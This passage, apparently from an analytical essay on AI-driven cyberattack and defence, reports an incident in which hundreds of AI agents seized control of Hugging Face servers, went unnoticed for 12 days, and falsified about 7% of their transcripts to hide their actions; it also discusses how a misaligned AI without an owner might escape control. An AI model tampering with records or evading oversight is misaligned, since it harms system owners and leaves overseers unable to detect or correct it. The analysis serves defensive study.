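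Many weaknesses are also mistakes by the people who set up a system, and no software update will remove these. noze reports that a configuration error gave one Hugging Face account far more power than it should have had, which gave the agents control of several groups of servers at once. Hugging Face concludes, in a passage Willison quotes, that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". A human intruder might have found the same account, but agents can try far more possibilities in a weekend. Defensive AI could look for such mistakes just as quickly, if the owner lets it inspect everything and acts on what it finds.

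### What the evidence says about ratios

We can't determine q, the attacker's advantage in skill, from any of these results. Researchers have measured attack and repair separately, and the contests they ran between the two were short. Nobody outside the companies knows how much computing power each side used in the July attack.

But the attack does show that total resources can be a poor guide to the outcome. OpenAI almost certainly had many times the computing power that its 700 attacking agents were using, and could have switched them off at any time. For 12 days after they reached the internet, this advantage made no difference because OpenAI didn't know what they were doing. As in Barak's inequality, the outcome depended on how much compute was spent on defence rather than how much OpenAI owned.

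Defenders also have to pay to find out what happened. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of AI services in their investigation, more than all seven teams spent on computing in DARPA's final. They still had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small falsifications that the agents had made to hide their actions. An attacker can therefore make defence more expensive by producing a huge number of records and tampering with a few of them.

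Luck also had a large effect. The agents got in on a weekend and found an account with too many permissions, and then many of them stopped for unexplained reasons. In the ratio form of the contest success function, so much luck would mean a low m. One incident isn't enough to estimate m, but it is a reason not to assume that m is high enough to make a large defensive lead nearly safe.

### How far cyber resembles other fields

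In some ways, defense is unusually easy in cybersecurity. Hugging Face rebuilt several groups of servers after losing control of them, but people killed in an epidemic cannot be brought back.

In other ways, cybersecurity favours attackers. An AI can practise on a private copy of its target software, find out within seconds whether an attempt worked, and try again thousands of times at little cost. An AI that wanted to make a weapon or build robots would need materials and laboratories, and its failed attempts might be slow, expensive and easy for others to notice. Work that depends on physical experiments would be much slower than the attacks in July.

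The July attackers also had an owner who wanted to stop them. By 23 July, OpenAI had reported shutting down all its work with the family of models that led the attack, and had locked the models away. A misaligned AI running on its own hardware, or working with a government that believed it was an ally, might have no such owner.

Finally, people can study only the attacks that somebody notices. Hugging Face could publish a timeline because it caught the agents, which had set off many warnings. A more careful attacker might go unnoticed and never appear in an incident report, so public reports probably make AI attackers look easier to catch than they are.
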